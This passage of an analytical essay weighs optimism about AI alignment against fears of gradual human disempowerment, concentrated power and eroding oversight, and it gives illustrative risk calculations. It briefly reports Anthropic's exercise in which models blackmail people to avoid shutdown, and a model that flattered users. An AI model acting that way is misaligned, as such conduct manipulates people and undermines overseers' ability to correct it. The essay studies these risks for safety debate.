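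But a client can dismiss a lawyer. If people could likewise take back what they had handed over, they could try an AI government and return to the old one if they disliked it. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though, people hand over control bit by bit to keep up with competitors and notice later that they cannot recover it. Even if they would have agreed to the result, that is different from having been asked.

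Duvenaud accepts that other beings might deserve the future more than people do, but he thinks it would be very strange if the best possible world required everyone now alive to die or suffer. He told Wiblin that his high probability of doom would fall to 5–10% if he valued whatever competition produced. Most of the difference between his forecast and an optimistic one therefore comes from his values rather than from a disagreement about what will happen. He also said he thinks people will most likely lose some influence gradually, then lose the rest when alignment fails after all. In that scenario, gradual disempowerment is partly a stage that weakens people before an ordinary AI takeover.

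### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people and AIs have over the economy, culture and politics, so that governments get some warning. Their co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, has been working with others on the Gradual Disempowerment Index for this purpose. Duvenaud admits that influence is hard to quantify. To measure a group's influence, a researcher has to say what the group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else.

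The statistics that are easiest to collect can be poor measures of human influence. Employment might fall sharply in a country whose citizens had voted to live on the profits of machines and could vote to stop, yet stay high in a country where everyone had a job approving decisions they did not understand. A parliament's records could show that humans cast every vote, even if AI had drafted all the bills and written the briefings that persuaded the members. A better test would be how often people got their way when they disagreed with AI advisers, and what they had to give up to get it.

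Duvenaud is also trying to make forecasts of such changes testable. He has been working with Alec Radford, who helped create the GPT models, and others to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. Researchers can measure how much probability such a model assigns to real headlines from 1940 and improve their method until its forecasts get better. They can then apply the same method to a current model to forecast the next ten years. These forecasts could cover things that a single statistic misses, such as what a future leader's biography might contain.

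The method is limited for this subject because states and companies still needed people to work and fight in every year that researchers can use for practice, including 1930 and 1940. A model could become very good at predicting events under those conditions and still be untested on what happens when states and companies no longer need people.

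## Are the optimism and the fears consistent?

A researcher can consistently expect every AI to do as it is told and still expect people to lose control of their future. Some of the fears have nothing to do with how well developers train a model, and others arise because the training works. Good training may also make some of the feared outcomes less likely. But if competition erodes oversight, as some fear, the optimism may no longer be justified, because the evidence for it comes from models that people were still monitoring and correcting.

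### Dangers that add up

*Alignment is not all you need* describes a world that has prevented malfunctions and common misuse, solved alignment, and agreed to use only AI that does what its operators intend. A model's training doesn't determine who owns it, and whoever controlled those systems would still control most of the world's productive capacity. The machines of the Industrial Revolution made workers more productive, whereas advanced AI might replace workers entirely.

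In the online discussion of Garriga-Alonso's essay, a critic described a company that wants its AI to stop anyone else from building human-level AI until 2125, otherwise disturb human life as little as possible, and then shut itself down permanently. The critic thought nobody was remotely on track to build an AI that would do this. Someone who appears to be Garriga-Alonso replied that the company could align such an AI, with about a 5% chance of failure. He partly agreed with the critic's guess that AI will disempower people by default, but he blamed economic competition and had "no clue" what to do about it. He also thought rule by a small group was fairly likely.

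If the two dangers are independent, the total risk can be high even if one of them is unlikely. Suppose misalignment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and structural failure has a 20% chance of causing one if misalignment does not. The total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20, or 20.8%. Perfect alignment would reduce it only to 20%, while halving the structural risk would reduce it to 10.9%.

One forum participant put the chance of extinction at about 5% and the chance of any lasting disaster, including extinction, at about 20%. Given those figures, someone who knew humanity would survive should still put the chance of a lasting disaster at about 16% (15 divided by 95). The participant had earlier lowered their estimate of doom from about 10% to under 5% as the technical outlook improved. The 5% covers extinction from any cause, not just misalignment, but most of the danger clearly comes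 from lasting disasters other than extinction.

Critch is not optimistic about alignment, but his figures illustrate the same point. He puts the chance of extinction through loss of control at 35%, and through the slow replacement of the human economy at a further 50%. In the comments on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader asked whether these were really separate, since technology advanced enough for the first would offer much quicker ways to kill everyone than the second. Critch replied that he counts every extinction that begins with a loss of control under the 35%, even if the economy then replaces people. The two categories therefore don't overlap, and he can add them to get 85%. If somebody solved the control problem completely, and the slow danger were as likely in the futures this saved as in the other 65%, the total risk would fall only from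 85% to about 77%.

One participant in the debate over *AI is easy to control* argued that if AI is easy to control, most proposals to pause it are hard to justify, and governments should concentrate on misuse, for instance by making AI companies check who their customers are. That would follow if misalignment were the only reason to pause, but the lack of preparation that worries Barak would remain no matter how well models behaved.

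### Whose alignment?

The optimism and the fears can also seem more compatible than they are if "alignment" means something different in each. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, counts a system as aligned whether it follows the values of one individual, an organisation or all of humankind. Most of the optimists' evidence is about whether systems do what their developers and users want, while most of the fears are about what happens to everyone else.

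Whether the optimism and the fears are consistent depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that models do what their developers want, researchers can expect alignment to be easy and still fear that some developers will want terrible things. If it means that models try to do what is good for people, the fear that they will help a ruler crush his critics is consistent with the optimism only if the ruler deceives the models or they cannot see what their work is for.

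*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* uses both meanings. Garriga-Alonso's thesis is about developers' intent, but he also calls the models "really nice" and thinks training pushes them quickly toward good values. If that niceness is robust, he needs to explain why nice models would serve the permanent ruler he fears. If a developer can train it away, his fear makes sense, but the niceness protects people only as long as developers want it to. Leike's remark that somebody could easily make an evil version of Claude supports the second possibility.

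Barak avoids this difficulty with a narrower definition. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he says that solving the technical problem means building AIs that follow the intent of their instructions in every situation and accurately report their reasoning and actions to people. They need not love humanity, and they may be able to carry out harmful orders. He compares this to cryptography, where a longer key makes a successful attack exponentially less likely. Companies still suffer break-ins, partly because programmers make mistakes and partly because it is hard to specify what a secure system is. Nobody yet knows whether extra computing power will improve the reliability of alignment as efficiently as a longer key improves secrecy.

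Critch applies a similar distinction to research. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on the people who receive it. An obedient AI can help its user write the code for a dangerous one, and a truthful AI can answer that user's questions. Tools for understanding models help developers build stronger models sooner. He therefore wants technical researchers to consider who will apply their ideas and how. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter, similarly concludes from decades of work on accidents in partly automated systems that engineers cannot make an AI system safe through model design alone. They must also analyse where people will use it, whom it affects and which institutions surround it.

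One reader objected that if an obedient AI destroyed the world on somebody's orders, alignment would have succeeded and things would have gone wrong anyway. The reader added that research on obedience still helps on average if uncontrolled AI is a much larger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people. That is a good reply for a pessimist about alignment. But Critch's argument should trouble optimists most, because an optimist who puts misalignment at 1% and worries mainly about power thinks AI that obeys the wrong people is the larger danger, and so cannot use this reply.

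Another reader suggested aligning AI with human flourishing instead of with its user's wishes. Critch agreed with the aim but replied that nobody can tell whether purely technical research will serve it without some model of how individuals, businesses and governments will use the results.

### Fears that grow as alignment improves

Pope's argument about centralised power starts from the premise that AI can be controlled, so evidence that it can be controlled strengthens his fear. Barak likewise says he fears AI in the hands of governments "precisely because" he expects developers to make it both superintelligent and obedient. He doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that might leak evidence of illegal spying, as Edward Snowden did, or disobey its instructions during a nuclear alert, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

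Alignment research can still do more good than harm, even if it makes a dangerous concentration of power more likely. Suppose failed alignment leads to catastrophe half the time, and successful alignment leads to a disastrous concentration of power 20% of the time. If the chance of success rises from 50% to 90%, the risk from concentrated power rises from 10% to 18%, but the total risk falls from 35% to 23%. More success would raise the total risk only if successful alignment were more likely to end in disaster than failed alignment.

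Alignment research can also bring powerful AI closer. Critch points out that companies almost immediately use any method that makes AI do what they want, to release products and to build tools for their own developers. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) similarly argues that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, because he thinks the basic danger of superhuman AI is that it gives people power and makes it easy for them to create dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes rogue. Critch does not think faster progress is always bad. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public grasp what was happening. He also mentions the argument that during a long delay, computing power could accumulate that a later AI could abruptly exploit.

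David Krueger describes a related danger in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better aligned one is useful enough that its owner has a huge incentive to deploy it, even though nobody knows how it works or can fully trust it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". He imagines a system that could earn him a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the owner's own risk of dying is only one in a million.

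Barak shares this worry about what he calls an "uncanny valley", and says that partial success in alignment concerns him more than total failure. He fears that companies will align AI well enough to deploy it, then discover too late that it fails badly in unusual situations. If he and Krueger are right, danger could rise for a while even as models steadily improve, because people will trust the models with more after each improvement.

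### What cheap alignment would make easier

Some of the feared outcomes become less likely if alignment is easy. Both companies in the two-developer example keep a review that puts little burden on them, and loyal AI advisers might warn people before they lose their influence. Barak also thinks society can cope with some bad AIs, as long as AIs faithful to responsible people do the vast majority of the world's AI computation and people work to give defenders the advantage over attackers.

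The first condition is easier to meet if making an AI trustworthy takes away little of its capability. Suppose responsible actors own 80 of every 100 units of computing power. If alignment reduces their AIs' capability by 10%, they have 72 units of effective capability against 20 for everyone else. If the reduction is 80%, they have only 16 against 20. This comparison assumes that capability adds up across machines, which would be wrong if one brilliant system could outwit a thousand mediocre ones. Barak's condition also requires the owners to be responsible, and keeping the loss of capability small does nothing to make them so.

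Easy alignment might still reduce how much goodwill the rest of humanity needs from its rulers. One argument in these debates is that an obedient superhuman AI would make helping people almost free, so a ruler with slightly more goodwill than ill will could improve everybody's life by giving an order. This is plausible for a ruler who is indifferent to the public. It offers less to a minority the ruler hates or to citizens the ruler fears, since such a ruler may want to keep them weak even when helping them costs nothing.

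Barak also argues that a law-abiding AI in government would not try to get around public records laws, as some officials do, and that journalists could request everything it had been asked and had written. He suggests requiring every AI in government to put the constitution and other laws above its other instructions. This would address much of his own fear of obedient officials, but only where a government accepts the rule and lets somebody check that it is followed, which the governments he fears most are unlikely to do.

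Some of the feared risks also offset one another. Competition may weaken oversight, but Barak thinks it gives companies a strong reason to release their models, since a company that hides its best model loses customers to an equally good rival. A monopolist could keep its models for internal research and use them to train their own successors. Barak compares such models to animals that evolve on an isolated island and says they could be dangerous in ways that are hard to predict. He doubts that any amount of testing by the company or outsiders could replace public use, and cites an incident in which OpenAI discovered only after release that a model was flattering its users. So a policy that protected oversight by leaving only one developer would concentrate power and remove one of the ways people find faults.

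### If oversight erodes

Garriga-Alonso's "by default" includes the effort that companies were making in late 2025. He told Hubinger that alignment was on track partly because Anthropic's researchers were doing a great job, that they should keep at it, and that humanity would be "in terrible shape" if everyone quit. Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, says more explicitly that knowing how to solve the problem is not enough unless people keep doing the work. If competition removed that effort, the good results from those years would be much weaker evidence about later models.

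Suppose the 1% risk from misalignment holds only while developers keep up their oversight, and rises to 15% if oversight erodes. If oversight has a 30% chance of eroding, the overall risk from misalignment is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 15%, or 5.2%. Adding a 20% risk of structural failure in the remaining cases brings the total to 24.2%.

On these numbers, the misalignment risk is 1% plus 14% times the chance of erosion, so it stays below 2% only if the chance of erosion is below about 7%. Pope and Belrose's figure of about 1% leaves out misuse, but a company that cuts its safety checks to save time is not misusing AI in their sense. A forecast would therefore have to account for such companies. If the figure instead describes only what happens when developers use the available methods properly, the actual risk could be much higher.

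An optimist's best answer is that 15% is far too high. Models with deeply rooted good values might behave almost as well with little supervision. If erosion raised the risk only to 2%, the misalignment total would be 1.3%, and the race would hardly affect it. So the optimism is consistent with the fear of competition only if good behaviour depends mainly on the model's values and much less on human supervision. Garriga-Alonso believes something close to this. But attacks fell a hundredfold after OpenAI restored the usual safeguards, which suggests that at least one recent model's behaviour still depended a lot on its surroundings.

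Competition might also make structural failure more likely in the same futures where it weakens oversight. In the next table, the structural risk is 41% where oversight erodes and 11% where it survives, so the weighted average is still 20%.

| | Oversight survives (70% chance) | Oversight erodes (30% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from misalignment | 1% | 15% |
| Structural catastrophe, if misalignment causes none | 11% | 41% |
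| Either | about 12% | about 50% |

The total is about 23.3%, slightly less than before, because more of the structural failures now fall in futures that misalignment would have ruined anyway. If erosion causes the extra structural risk, ensuring that oversight survives would cut the total to about 12%. Reducing the misalignment risk under good oversight from 1% to zero would cut the total by only about 0.6 percentage points. A person with these beliefs should therefore care far more about whether companies keep using their methods than about perfecting those methods.

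Oversight might also weaken without a race. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that science corrects its errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the alignment research, they would tend to make the same mistakes and miss them in each other's work. The reader thought researchers could not solve this by checking only the difficult parts, because a model makes small judgements throughout a project, from how to write the code to which results to plot. Leike's plan to automate his own team's work would then produce far more checking, but much less of it would be independent.

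### What the researchers did

Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. A low risk alone would not justify this, because the value of the work depends on how much one more person can reduce the risk. Suppose 100 extra researchers could either halve a risk of 1% or reduce a risk of 20% by a fiftieth. They would do more good working on the smaller risk, which they would cut by 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.4. Garriga-Alonso's advice to Hubinger, that Anthropic's team should continue while "the rest of us" do something else, is consistent if extra people would add little to that team's work. The advice would turn out badly if too many people followed it, or if competition pulled Anthropic's team onto other work.

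He has not left the field completely. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him in its profile *Adrià Garriga-Alonso* as an independent researcher working on open-source "self-alignment", among other things. The profile lists his interests as AI welfare, computing hardware and scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. His interest in welfare matches his concern for digital minds. His interest in oversight fits someone who is fairly but not fully convinced better than someone who considers the problem solved.

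Critch's choice is more surprising. He expects most of the danger from loss of control before 2030 and most of the danger from a shrinking human economy in the decade after, yet he spends most of his time on the second. He runs a company now called HealthcareAgents, according to MATS's *Andrew Critch*, and remains a research scientist at an AI safety centre in Berkeley. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he says he still spends 1 to 1.5 working days a week on the control problem. He began working on it in 2012, when few others did, and thinks it is now much less neglected. He also believes he is good at anticipating problems about five years ahead, and would find it worthwhile to help patients even if humanity did not survive.

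These reasons fit Critch's beliefs. None of them implies that alignment is easy, so his move into health care should not count as support for the optimists' view. He says he is glad that others are working on obedience, but remains dismayed that so few people ask how to manage an economy in which obedient AI can do all human work.

Barak's decision to stay in alignment research follows from his fear of partial success. He wants obedience and honesty to reach "multiple 9’s of reliability" before companies use AI where failure would be serious. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would cut failures to a tenth, and he thinks market pressure alone will not deliver that kind of progress. But the same work makes AI more useful to the governments he fears. He hopes society can first get used to AI in commercial settings, and he would much rather the most advanced systems help cure cancer, or simply make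 money, than run mass surveillance. He relies on other people, however, to control whether companies or governments are first to adopt what he helps build.

Leike's optimism and fears are the easiest to reconcile, since he thinks the problem is solvable but not yet solved, and he works on solving it. His essay also gives Garriga-Alonso some support. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If AI multiplies what existing teams can do, each outsider who leaves matters less, although teams that use the same AI will also share more of its mistakes.

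### Who has a motive to exaggerate?

Garriga-Alonso says people who work on a problem have an incentive to exaggerate it, because doing so protects their jobs and sense of importance. He also uses this bias as evidence, trusting FAR.AI's study of jailbreaks partly because safety researchers are unlikely to be biased against finding problems. This reasoning is sound when such researchers report good news, but the study's results were mixed, and knowing the researchers' motives doesn't make those results any better.

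A remark quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026) seems to support the accusation. In Anthropic's blackmail exercise, models blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. A member of the company's alignment science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

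Researchers who choose a scenario because it is vivid still get a real result, but they learn more about what a model can do under pressure than about how often it would do it in ordinary use. Policymakers may not notice the difference. The exercise also gave developers a specific fault to work on. Leike reports that Anthropic wrote training material against this family of behaviour, and that the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic sells the model, so the likely bias in this report is towards reassurance rather than alarm.

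People at AI companies gain if customers and regulators believe that AI is controllable. Barak works for OpenAI, and he thanks its chief executive, Sam Altman, among others, for comments on *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, but says the opinions are his own. Some critics suspect that companies let staff express concern about AI only until it interferes with business. Yet Barak wrote in that essay that competition would leave safety underfunded, and Leike says that nobody has solved alignment for superhuman AI. Neither claim does much to help sell AI. Garriga-Alonso had no AI product to defend, though people about to leave a field may find it comforting to think they are no longer needed there.

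Critch thinks large alliances form partly by getting people to treat "alignment", "technical safety", "security" and "existential safety" as the same thing. A donor who fears extinction, a company that wants a more obedient product and a ministry that wants reliable weapons could all sincerely support alignment research. They would discover their disagreement only when the research succeeded and somebody had to decide whom the AI should obey.
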